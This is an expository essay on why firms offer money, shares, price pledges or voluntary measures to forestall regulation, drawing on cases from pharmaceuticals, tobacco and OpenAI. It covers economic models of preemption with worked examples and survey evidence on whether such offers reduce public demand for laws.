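# Benefit-Sharing Offers by Industry as a Way to Head Off Regulation

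## What firms offer, and what they hope to prevent

In early July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was in preliminary talks about giving the United States government 5% of its shares, Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Two weeks earlier, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had announced a bill that would take 50% of the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

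A benefit-sharing offer is a proposal by a firm or industry to give the public, a government or a community money, shares, lower prices or services. OpenAI's proposal is a recent example. Firms often make such offers when they expect a tax, price control, lawsuit or ban. They may hope to preempt regulation by acting first, so that lawmakers or claimants drop, delay or weaken the measure.

The regulatory threat is the harsher rule a firm might face if it does nothing, weighted by how likely that rule is. If managers put the chance of a 50% levy at one in ten, the levy costs shareholders 5% of the company on average, so giving away 5% would leave them no worse off if the gift were certain to prevent the levy. Threats can take forms other than a bill. *Ruling by bullying*, a study of how officials pressure internet companies, counts everything from verbal pressure to hearings, white papers and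 legislative inquiries. For American drug makers in the spring of 1993, the threat was a leak that Hillary Clinton's task force on health reform would impose price controls. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) reports that, by one measure, drug companies' shares lost over 40% of their market-adjusted value during the year in which the administration drew up its plan. The plan, released that September, contained no price controls on drugs.

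### Charity, self-regulation and penalties

A corporate donation, such as money for a museum wing, becomes an offer only when the company ties it, openly or privately, to a rule it wants to avoid. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it has done so. In 1999 Philip Morris launched a programme, known inside the company as PM21, that advertised its donations to the arts and to work on homelessness and domestic abuse. Staff wrote in confidential papers that the aim was "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris". PM21 falls somewhere between charity and an offer, since *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* reports that the tobacco companies took up such programmes both to improve their image and to prevent legal and regulatory action.

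Technical self-regulation changes how a firm makes or sells its product, while a benefit-sharing offer changes who receives the proceeds. After the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical manufacturers' association made every member sign up to Responsible Care, a set of health, safety and environmental codes. The codes gave no money to anyone outside the industry. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, call such measures private regulation, which they define as firms' voluntary efforts to restrain their own behaviour. These measures can have the same political purpose as a cash offer. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, quote a technical director of the home-appliance makers' association who thought the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the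 government". A pledge to hold prices down fits both descriptions, but it counts as benefit-sharing because it leaves money with buyers.

Penalties are easier to separate from offers, because a court sets them and the firm cannot refuse. Settlements belong with offers, because the company bargains over the terms and usually wants a release in exchange. A release is a promise by a government or claimant not to sue over specified past or future conduct.

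### What firms give, what they want, and in what form

Cash is the simplest benefit to offer, and a firm may recover much of it from customers through higher prices. The proportion of a cost recovered this way is called the pass-through. Shares in the firm give their holders a reason to want it to make profits, since the shares' value depends on them. Service duties, such as an obligation to supply every household in a territory, commit the firm to customers it might otherwise leave out. Jobs and development funds around a mine or a data centre go to a small number of people, often those best able to obstruct the project.

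Price cuts are easy to announce but hard to check. In 1993 the drug makers coordinated increases in their published list prices much more visibly than they coordinated the prices that hospitals and drugstores paid after negotiation. Ellison and Wolfram leave open whether the companies tried and failed to restrain the negotiated prices or were mostly interested in "window dressing".

In return, some firms want no law at all, as the drug makers did. Others accept that a law is coming and bargain over its contents. Alcoa, the aluminium producer, testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation in the United States. One of its executives stressed that the law should take past progress into account when allocating emission permits, and Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gases 22.5% from their 1990 level. The economist Thomas Lyon described the case in *Regulation* (2003), the Cato Institute's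 policy magazine. Firms facing lawsuits want a release from the claims. A utility may want an exclusive franchise, the legal right to be the only supplier of a service in a territory. Sometimes firms gain goodwill, which nobody writes into a contract. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* lists allies among policymakers and a defence in litigation as benefits that tobacco companies drew from their programmes against youth smoking.

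How easily a firm can back out of an offer depends largely on the offer's form. In 1990 the drug company Merck publicly promised to raise prices no faster than inflation, but a company can drop a promise of that kind. In March 1993 the industry's trade association tried to strengthen such promises by asking the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law. It needed one because competitors who agree on prices risk prosecution even when they agree to keep them low. The exemption would have let the association require independent audits and deal with firms that deviated. The department refused that October.

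A contract binds the parties that sign it, such as a mining company and a nearby community. A settlement ends a legal claim and often carries a court's authority. A statute can bind firms that never agreed to it, which is why a company with weaker competitors may prefer one. An offer can also change form. The cigarette makers' 1997 proposal needed an act of Congress, and when Congress did not pass one, the companies signed a settlement with the states.

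### Evidence of motive

Firms seldom announce that they are trying to prevent a law, and an offer made for that purpose can look the same as one made for other reasons. Lyon considered three explanations for voluntary environmental improvements: cutting pollution saves money, customers pay more for clean products, and firms want to influence regulation. He gave most weight to the last. His best evidence against the savings explanation came from Dow Chemical's plant in Midland, Michigan. Dow worked there with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and cut toxic emissions by 37% while saving $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to do the same, and none accepted. They might have refused for reasons unrelated to savings, such as reluctance to show the group their accounts.

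When an offer succeeds, investigators also cannot observe the law that would have passed without it. Health reform failed in 1994 for many reasons, and Ellison and Wolfram do not claim that the drug makers' restraint caused the failure. They cite an earlier study by Olmstead and Rhode of oil companies that appeared to lower prices in 1920, when the government seemed about to intervene. Olmstead and Rhode concluded that the hypothesis was "nearly impossible to test".

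Some evidence still helps, and the most accessible is the timing of the pledges. No other major drug company joined Merck's pledge in 1990. By March 1993, with the task force at work, nine companies had made one, and according to a later Federal Trade Commission document, twelve more did so that year. Drug price growth slowed most sharply between 1992 and 1993. Other changes in the market could also have slowed it, so Ellison and Wolfram compared firms that had more to fear from regulation with firms that had less. They judged this by the share of each company's sales in drug classes taken mainly by the elderly, reasoning that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, gave the government a ready means of controlling those prices. They also used the years left on each company's patents.

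Between April and October 1993, 82 of the 162 list-price changes in a sample of leading drugs fell between 4.15% and 4.25%. Companies that sold more to the elderly were more likely to choose an increase in that range. In the same months of 1992, before political pressure peaked, those companies had tended towards larger increases. The evidence is only suggestive, because the link with sales to the elderly is significant only at the 10% level in 1993 and patent life made no difference to which companies joined in. Companies with longer patent lives increased their political donations more, so companies may have treated donations and pledges as substitutes.

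The timing of OpenAI's proposal is mixed evidence on whether it was a response to government pressure. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, reported that news of the talks came days after Washington had delayed one of the company's models. But according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI had first taken the idea to the White House more than a year earlier, which was well before the Sanders bill existed.

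Internal documents are far better evidence, but far rarer. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, concluded from once-secret company papers that the industry began these programmes in the 1980s to forestall legislation. One of Philip Morris's written criteria for success, quoted in Youth Today's *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (2002), was a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed restricting or banning our sales". These papers are available only because legal action and the settlements of 1998 forced the companies to open their files, an estimated 40 million pages according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. Few other industries have had to do the same, so a lack of such papers elsewhere proves little about their motives.

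Sometimes the firm or the government states the condition outright. The drug makers' association told the Justice Department that its price programme was temporary and would end if Congress adopted the Clinton plan. It did not mention what would happen if the plan failed. In the more recent drug-price agreements, the government sets the condition. ICLE, a policy group that opposes the scheme, describes a framework in which the Commerce Department makes tariff relief depend on a company signing a pricing agreement.

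The last test is what the firm does once the threat has passed. If the drug makers had limited price increases only to defeat the Clinton plan, one would expect prices to jump after Congress gave up on it in September 1994. Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected companies made up for the increases they had forgone, and inferred that consumers kept the gain. Politics may have mattered less than it seemed. It is equally possible that managers expected the issue to return, in which case the threat had not passed.

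### Constraint and entrenchment

A firm's motive for making an offer matters less to the public than the offer's lasting effects. A constraint is a lasting limit on the firm created by its offer, such as an enforceable duty or a law modelled on the offer. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage the firm gains from the offer, which may be protection from competitors, immunity from lawsuits, or a government that depends on its payments.

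A firm can benefit when its voluntary commitment becomes a rule for everyone. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Its patents had expired and margins were low. In 1988, after new scientific evidence, it volunteered to stop production by 1999. Two years later governments amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, to phase out the gases by 2000. DuPont's promise had more or less become an obligation for everyone, and because DuPont led in substitutes, it gained more than any other producer. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, or supporting a rule or payment because it burdens competitors more than oneself. Lyon judged that the environmental gain probably outweighed any loss of competition, so a firm's entrenchment does not prove that the public lost. DuPont was changing its product, not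 sharing its proceeds, but a company that proposes an equal levy on itself and all its competitors invites the same suspicion.

Five questions help distinguish the outcomes of cases ranging from an 1898 electricity franchise to a 2026 share pledge. What threat did the firm face? Who bears the cost? Who can enforce the offer? Who gained a stake in the firm's success? What happened to the law afterwards?

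Someone other than the firm often bears the cost of these offers. Smokers or electricity customers may pay through higher prices, and Ellison and Wolfram point out that cheaper drugs now could reduce research and so harm future patients. Enforcement is also a concern. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, British tobacco companies had a voluntary agreement to restrict marketing that reached children, but researchers later documented that children still saw it widely.

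Axios observed that if Washington owned part of OpenAI, it would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The Sanders bill would also make the public a shareholder, but it would give a public commission voting shares that it could use to block company decisions. A shareholder with votes has different reasons to care about the share price than one who only receives dividends, and different ways to act on those reasons.

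An offer may lead the public to think the problem is under control, or it may persuade them that the problem is real and needs a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) presents these as competing hypotheses. Congress shelved the health plan after the drug makers' pledges, which fits the first hypothesis, while governments tightened the treaty after DuPont's promise, which fits the second.

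## How economists model an offer that heads off regulation

Citizens who want a rule must learn what it would do for them, find one another, agree on a demand and lobby for it. This takes time and money whether or not they win. The main economic theory of preemption starts from that burden. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, models a firm's voluntary measures as a way to make the campaign not worth the trouble. The firms in the model offer to reduce pollution, but much the same reasoning covers rebates, price restraint or payments to a town.

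### The three-stage game

The model has a group of identical firms and a much larger group of identical consumers, who buy the product and suffer from the pollution. In the first stage, the firms choose how much abatement to volunteer, which may be none. In the second, the consumers see the offer and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, they share a fixed organising cost and then spend more on lobbying, while the firms lobby against them. The relative lobbying effort of the two sides determines how much further abatement the law requires. If the consumers stay out, there is no law. In the third stage, the firms produce and sell at a cost that rises with their total abatement. Maxwell and colleagues set the firms' own organising cost at zero, because firms are few and can easily work out what a rule would cost them.

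Economists solve such a game backward. The firms calculate their profit at each level of abatement, then the law that a campaign would win, and then what consumers would have left after paying for the campaign. The smallest offer that prevents a campaign leaves consumers as well off as they would be if they campaigned. Because consumers would have to pay for a campaign, the firms can usually prevent one with less abatement than the law would have required.

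If organising is expensive enough, consumers stay out of politics even when the firms offer nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call such consumers "blockaded". Below that cost, the firms have to make an offer, which must grow as organising gets cheaper. When organising is very cheap, the necessary offer may cost the firms more than fighting and losing, in which case they offer nothing and wait for the campaign.

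### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that Z units of abatement give the public a benefit of 20Z − Z² and cost a single firm 6Z. The benefit grows more slowly as Z rises and peaks at Z = 10. A campaign would win a law requiring Z = 8, which is worth 160 − 64 = 96 to the public and costs the firm 48.

If the campaign for the law costs 40, the public nets 56 from winning it. The firm must then offer the smallest Z for which 20Z − Z² = 56. That Z is about 3.4 and costs the firm about 20 instead of 48. If the campaign costs 10, the public nets 86, so the firm must offer about 6.3 and spend about 38. If the campaign costs more than 96, the law is not worth winning and the firm offers nothing.

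Cash would work less well than abatement here. To match the 56 that a campaign would bring the public, the firm would have to hand over 56 in cash, so it would rather lose the campaign and pay 48. Abatement costs the firm less because the public values the first units at far more than the 6 that each costs the firm. Cash works better against a tax, which only moves money from one side to the other. If a campaign costing 40 would win a levy of 48, a payment of 8 is enough to stop it. Offers of cash or shares should therefore work best against threats to take cash or shares, and worse against rules about how a firm makes its product.

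In the full model, preemption fails when campaigning is very cheap because the law adds to whatever the firms have volunteered. The example so far leaves this out, so even if the campaign cost nothing, the firm would have to offer only 8, the same amount the law would take. Suppose instead that after an offer of V, a campaign would bring the total to 8 + V/4. After an offer of 8, a campaign would raise the total to 10, where the public's benefit is 100 instead of 96. If the campaign costs less than 4, the offer of 8 does not stop it, and a larger offer would cost the firm more than offering nothing and losing.

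This boundary depends on how much lobbying would cost the firm. If fighting the campaign would cost 3, the firm would offer up to 8.5 to avoid the fight, and it could preempt any campaign costing more than 2.25. If fighting would cost 12, it could afford to offer 10, the most the public wants, and no campaign would start. This is why Maxwell and colleagues find that preemption can be profitable even when organising is free, provided lobbying is expensive enough.

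### Free-riding, and who gains

With more than one firm, each would like the others to pay for the offer. Suppose the firm in the simple case, where a campaign always ends in a law requiring 8 units, is split into two equal halves. The law counts what either has volunteered and divides the rest equally between them. If a campaign costs 10, each firm has to volunteer about 3.1 units to prevent it, at a cost of 19. If one volunteers nothing, the campaign goes ahead, but that firm pays for only half of the remaining 4.9 units, which costs it 15. Both firms have this incentive, so the offer collapses. If a campaign costs 40, each firm's half of the offer costs it 10 and shirking would cost it 19, so the offer survives. Acting separately, the two firms can stop only campaigns that cost more than about 18. Deciding jointly, they could stop cheaper ones too.

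Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting competitors coordinate on voluntary measures, as the drug makers asked the Justice Department to allow in 1993. They are also wary of public money for consumer advocates, because if organising becomes too cheap for consumers, firms may give up on voluntary measures and both sides then pay for a political fight they could have avoided.

Their case depends on the public gaining from preemption. In the simple example, the public gets 56 with or without preemption, and the firm, which moves first, keeps the whole saving. The public does gain if a campaign can build on the offer. At a campaign cost of 40, the firm must then volunteer about 3.6, which is worth 59 to the public. Consumers come out ahead because the campaign they give up by accepting would have gone better for them than one against a firm that had volunteered nothing.

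Maxwell and colleagues prove this in general, provided that lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's extra lobbying is. An offer then makes consumers lobby less and firms lobby more if the two sides still contest regulation, but total abatement still rises. If the condition fails, an offer might weaken consumers' lobbying so much that they would have been better off without the offer.

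Beating the campaign is also a modest standard. In the full model, the many consumers free-ride on one another, so a campaign leads to less abatement than would be best for firms and consumers together, and a voluntary offer can lead to even less. The example differs from the model here, since its campaign leads to 8 and the joint best is 7. The example also ignores prices. In the model, consumers pay part of the cost of abatement through the product's price, which limits how much abatement they want.

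Both the example and the model make a larger assumption, that the firm keeps its word. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind commitments that are hard to reverse, such as pollution abatement built into a production line, or a forest owner selling an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs. Merck made no comparable commitment to back its pledge on prices.

### Uncertain laws and the timing of offers

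In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell 2004), a campaign can fail, whereas in the game above it always wins something. An environmental group decides whether to pay for a campaign, which sends the legislature a bill requiring half a unit of abatement. The bill passes with a known probability. Each unit of abatement is worth 1 to the group, and abatement costs the industry the square of the amount. To deter a campaign, the industry must volunteer half a unit minus the ratio of the campaign's cost to the probability of passage.

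Suppose the campaign costs 0.05, a tenth of what the law would be worth to the group. If the bill has less than a 10% chance of passing, the group stays out even without an offer. Between 10% and about 17%, the industry makes a small offer, which is enough to keep the group out. Between about 17% and 75%, it offers nothing, because the necessary offer would be expensive and the bill may well fail. Above about 75%, it makes offers again, close to what the law would require. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue slowly gains support, there could be an early burst of voluntary action, a quiet period and then a second burst.

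An offer made when a law looks remote can therefore still be an attempt to preempt it, so the date of OpenAI's first approach to the White House does not rule out that motive.

Firms may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost its organisers. Lyon and Maxwell simulated this uncertainty with a 90% chance of passage. When campaigns were expensive on average, more uncertainty raised the industry's best offer from 0.32 to 0.37, because the industry offers more to guard against an unusually well-organised group. When campaigns were cheap on average, more uncertainty cut the best offer from 0.45 to 0.39, because deterring a well-organised group would cost too much and the industry makes a smaller offer aimed only at a weak one. Lyon and Maxwell infer that a group which firms expect to stay quiet does better by seeming unpredictable.

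Some voluntary programmes appear only after the threat of regulation has passed. In 1993 industry lobbying defeated President Clinton's proposed energy tax, and later that year his administration released a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary schemes. For *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), Lyon and Maxwell interviewed current and former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, none of whom mentioned regulatory threats as a reason for creating such schemes. The government lacked the power to compel firms to act, so it offered them small subsidies. Johnson & Johnson joined several of the schemes mainly for what amounted to subsidies, such as technical advice and free software.

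### Bargaining with a regulator

In Maxwell's model, firms make a single offer to a crowd, which accepts it or campaigns. Often, though, a firm faces an agency that can negotiate. Segerson and Miceli model this case in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a companion to their better-known 1998 article. An agency and a polluter bargain, knowing that a law may follow if they fail to agree. Suppose that in the worked example a law requiring Z = 8 has an even chance of passing if talks fail. The firm then expects to pay 24 and will accept any agreement up to Z = 4. An agency that cares only about the public's benefit expects a benefit of 48 and will accept anything above about 2.8. If the law's chance rises to three in four, the range both will accept moves up to between 4.7 and 6. Where they settle in the range depends on how well each side bargains.

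Segerson and Miceli find that when there is only one firm, an agreement that suits both sides always exists. The agreement generally produces more abatement when a law is more likely, and it may reach the level that is best for society if the law is likely enough. When there are several firms, free-riding makes agreement less likely, but Dawson and Segerson (2000) find in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that some firms still have a reason to join. If these models are right, firms should make offers when an agency has a plausible bill in hand, and larger offers when the bill is more likely to pass.

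A firm may also volunteer something before the talks begin, and that can hurt the public. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the firm moves first, the agency then proposes an agreement, and the agency pushes for a law only if the talks fail. It can make a law more likely by gathering evidence and persuading legislators, and it works harder at this the more the law would improve on what the firm already does. The agency's threat therefore weakens as the firm volunteers more.

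Suppose an agency values a requirement Z at 14Z − Z², the public's benefit minus the firm's cost. Its ideal law sets Z = 7 and is worth 49. Passing that law with probability p takes effort the agency values at 49p². If the firm volunteers nothing, the agency would aim for an even chance of passage, and a tough negotiator could get an agreement at Z = 3.5. If the firm first volunteers one unit, the agency would aim for only a 37% chance, and the best agreement it can get falls to Z = 3.2. The value to society drops from about 36.8 to 34.6. If no agreement is possible, the same voluntary unit raises society's expected gain from about 12.3 to 19.6, because the agency puts less effort into the bill and the public keeps the voluntary unit if the bill fails.

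Fleckinger and Glachant prove both halves of this result in general. They also find that a firm volunteers before negotiating only when it faces a strong negotiator, because it does well enough in talks with a weak one. If governments forbade their agencies to make such agreements, this would help only where the agency is weak. However, volunteering makes no difference to welfare if the agency's effort changes how strict the law is rather than how likely it is to pass.

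These models assume that the government negotiates for what is best for society. *Aspects of the political economy of environmental voluntary agreements* (Hansen, 2005) considers governments with other aims. A government that disagrees with its legislature may get a deal closer to its own wishes by negotiating with industry, because the legislature takes no part in the talks. A government that fears criticism may also want an industry association to blame for missed targets. After reviewing a set of case studies with these motives in mind, Hansen thought blame-shifting might often explain the agreements, in which case they would achieve less than the laws they replaced, at a higher cost. He did not consider the evidence conclusive.

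### Threats for sale, and rules that firms want

Politicians may also make the threat with no wish to carry it out. The legal scholar Fred McChesney called this rent extraction, where a rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. According to Sidak's *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, McChesney's central argument is that officials enrich themselves by taking part of the wealth they refrain from seizing altogether. Earlier theorists had focused on how governments create rents for favoured industries by protecting them from competition. McChesney wanted to add to that view, not replace it, according to a review published by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank.

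In the worked example, a politician who could impose the rule at will could ask the firm for anything up to 48. The organising cost would not matter, because nobody would need to organise. Such offers would probably follow soon after an official's threat, reflect what the firm stands to lose, and hold off the rule only for a while, since the same official or a successor can make the threat again. The American arrangement in which drug companies get tariff relief for signing pricing agreements partly fits this pattern, although the official benefit goes to buyers of medicine. A politician responding to angry voters can look the same from outside. If the threat disappears once the firm has paid, even though voters want the rule as much as before, that suggests the politician was seeking the payment.

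Some firms may want a rule because it raises their rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the general strategy. Suppose a large producer makes a good for 7 while its smaller rivals make it for 10, and the rivals' cost sets the price at 10. A rule that adds 1 to the large firm's unit cost and 3 to the rivals' raises the price to 13, so the large firm's margin grows from 3 to 5. An equal levy of 1 per unit on every firm would leave its margin at 3, because customers would pay the full levy through a higher price. If only the large firm paid the levy, the price would stay at 10 and the levy would come out of its profit. A company that proposes a levy on its whole industry may therefore be offering much less than it appears to.

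Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, argue that raising rivals' costs is more credible than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive others out, and that it can be profitable even if the rivals survive and the firm does not dominate its market. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, accept the logic, but they examined two well-known cases, found that the facts did not fit the theory, and judged its practical uses "extremely limited". However, they studied private conduct under antitrust law. When a firm obtains a statute, the government imposes the cost on rivals for it, which removes one of the difficulties.

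A firm with this motive has no reason to act until a law is expected, unless it plans to propose the law itself. It can offer generous terms because customers and competitors bear much of the cost. It will also want the obligation to be compulsory and permanent, as DuPont's promise on refrigerant gases became. A firm trying to prevent a law, by contrast, would prefer to keep its obligation voluntary.

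### The commitment problem

The threat of regulation fades when the scandal leaves the news or an election changes the legislature. While the public still has the power to insist on something else, it has to decide whether to believe a firm's promise.

Suppose the worked example lasts two years and the public can campaign only in the first. A law won that year gives the public 96 in each year, or 152 in total after the campaign cost of 40. If the public expects the firm to drop its offer after a year, no offer of abatement is large enough, because the most the firm can usefully provide is Z = 10, which is worth 100. If the firm can commit to both years, about 5.1 units a year is enough, because that is worth 76 a year to the public. The firm gains from the commitment, which costs it 61 over the two years, while the law would cost it 96.

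Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this reasoning to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote. An elite facing unrest could have offered money, but people who might revolt knew that the payments could stop once the unrest ended. Extending the vote made the promise believable because it changed who would decide on redistribution from then on. In these terms, a price pledge resembles the money, while a share with voting rights, or a contract that a community can enforce in court, is closer to the vote.

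The historical argument is disputed. *Why did the elites extend the suffrage* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) offers an explanation for peaceful extensions of the vote that does not depend on the threat of revolution. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2017) tests Acemoglu and Robinson's theory on Russia's Great Reforms of the 1860s. Peasants received less representation in districts with a history of unrest, as the theory would predict. Where unrest is likely to return, the elite has a reason to keep redistributing and need not give up power. But the pattern of redistribution in later years did not fit the commitment mechanism. If the prediction about unrest carries over to firms, a company that faces a permanent agency or a standing campaign group can rely on less binding promises than a company that faces a single burst of public anger.

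When a firm's promise has no legal force, the public can punish a broken promise only by bringing the bill back. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models when that threat is enough to make the firm comply. The firm compares the cost of keeping its promise now with the discounted cost of a law later, including what it would spend on lobbying. If the law would cost 48, leaving lobbying aside, a patient firm that values next period's costs at 90% will keep any promise costing up to 43. An impatient firm that values them at 50% will keep only promises costing up to 24, and may sign a more ambitious one to gain time. Either firm would keep the offer of 3.4 units, which costs 20, but only the patient firm would keep the offer of 6.3 units, which costs 38. A well-organised public gets larger promises, which an impatient firm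 is most likely to break.

Governments have trouble committing themselves too. Fleckinger and Glachant point out that when a firm acts voluntarily on its own, the regulator promises nothing in return. The firm can spend its 20 and still face the same bill a year later, and under rent extraction a firm that has paid once becomes a more attractive target. The firm therefore has good reason to ask for a release, an exclusive franchise or a statute. Any of these is harder for the next government to withdraw than an informal understanding. These terms protect the firm equally well if the public later decides it accepted too little.

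## Do voluntary measures weaken demand for regulation?

In the economists' models, an offer prevents a law by persuading citizens that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. Researchers have looked for that reaction in survey experiments, and for its causes and consequences in pollution records and tax returns. Their work bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that the threat of regulation makes firms act voluntarily, that voluntary action lowers demand for a law, and that firms deliver what they promise. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, chemical companies might cut pollution because they fear a law, yet voters might keep demanding it, or the companies might promise cuts, never make them, and still escape the law.

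Nearly all of this evidence concerns pollution. People may react differently to money, since a household can see a rebate on its own bill but usually has to rely on a company's claims about cleaner air. Only the research on corporate charity covers payments by firms, and none of the experiments offered people part ownership of a firm they might want to regulate.

### Voters, activists and officials

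Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, government officials, and activists recruited with help from Audubon, the bird-conservation society. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter environmental laws, especially when every company in an industry had joined. Industry-wide offers are also the hardest for firms to organise, because each firm can free-ride on the others. Like most survey research, the experiments are limited because they record what people say after reading a description, while a real campaign can last for years and includes opponents who attack the offer.

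Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, reported two further experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the American population. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is the usual label for such corporate commitments.) In one, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and some learned that the company supported or opposed a bill requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility but did not make its position on the bill more persuasive.

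In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make an effect as easy to find as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have fixed views on them and because Malhotra's team had found its largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's voluntary efforts, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. The researchers also gave them arguments against regulation so that they would feel free to oppose it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared people who had read different materials, and by about 5 when they compared each person's own answers. The 3-point rise was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

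Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* had presented reassurance and encouragement as competing hypotheses. If both effects occur at once, they may largely cancel out, and the balance could differ between issues.

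Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide action, this time asking the same people for their views with and without the information. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, which was only marginally significant. The effect on ordinary voters is therefore probably small even when a whole industry takes part. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on activists and officials, the groups that matter most in the models of preemption, and they note that little can be concluded from their results about how pledges affect activist campaigns or direct lobbying.

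Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested how accusations of greenwashing, or exaggerating environmental efforts, affect public demand for regulation in a survey of 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary measures by retailers to replace disposable plastic, or by car importers to sell more electric vehicles. The rest read the same claims followed by a magazine-style article that accused the firms of greenwashing.

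Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's belief in the measures' effectiveness by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, about 41% of a standard deviation. But it had no significant effect on support for a law that would sharply reduce disposable products or petrol and diesel cars. Support for compulsory company reports was only 0.16 points higher among people who read the accusation than among those who read the firms' claims alone, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

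The Swiss respondents thought less of the promise once they heard it was hollow, but they did not ask for a law in its place. This casts doubt on the idea that the public can punish a broken promise by reviving the bill. Kolcava suggests that many already had firm views, especially on plastic, where support for a law was high from the start. He concludes that organised petitions and campaigns check firms more reliably than shifts in general opinion do.

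The effect also differed by political views. People on the left and people with strong environmental views became less supportive of government intervention after reading the firms' claims, and the accusation did not raise their support above that of the neutral group. People on the right became more supportive, if their views changed at all. Kolcava could not assign political views at random, so these comparisons are only suggestive. If they hold, voluntary measures reassure the people most likely to campaign for a law, and the effect on potential organisers could be larger than the small average effect. A related Swiss paper by Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, listed in NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, also concluded that business initiatives can reduce public pressure.

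*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) tested the effect of a financial opportunity rather than a description of a company's good deeds. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, the experiment offered participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation, measured by voting intentions and political donations. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results, and the estimates suggest a modest increase in support. Donations are better evidence than answers on an opinion scale because donors give up money. However, participants did not become shareholders in a company that the law would restrain, as they would if they accepted shares from a firm facing regulation.

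### Opinion on AI companies

Recent research on AI has tested messages and attitudes more than companies' pledges. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. People may therefore want less regulation when they think a technology is beneficial, but the messages described AI in general and did not mention company pledges.

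Many Americans doubt the motives of companies that propose rules for their own industry. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, published by the polling firm Verasight in June 2026, reported a survey of 1,690 adults on the regulations that AI companies propose. Of the respondents, 43% thought the proposals were meant mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public, and 15% thought the two motives were equal. A third were unsure. This suspicion should make an AI company's offer less persuasive, but the Swiss results suggest that suspicion alone does not create demand for a law.

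*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents judged packages of rules whose features varied. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, but respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. People who trusted technology firms were no more or less supportive of regulation than others, so goodwill may not do much to protect a company from regulation. But this is a correlation within a survey, and people who come to trust a company because of a generous offer could behave differently.

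The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* that 57% of voters would ban a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. A firm that makes an offer hopes for a similar shift from the harshest option to a milder one. But these safeguards were compulsory, and the same voters preferred required reviews of AI to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%.

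### Conservation groups and toxic releases

The 1998 paper that contains the three-stage game also has the best-known test of whether the threat of regulation produces voluntary action. Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states between 1987 and 1992. The chemicals were unregulated, yet total releases fell by 40%. The economists used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, since existing members are easier to organise. Releases fell more in states with higher membership, as the model predicts.

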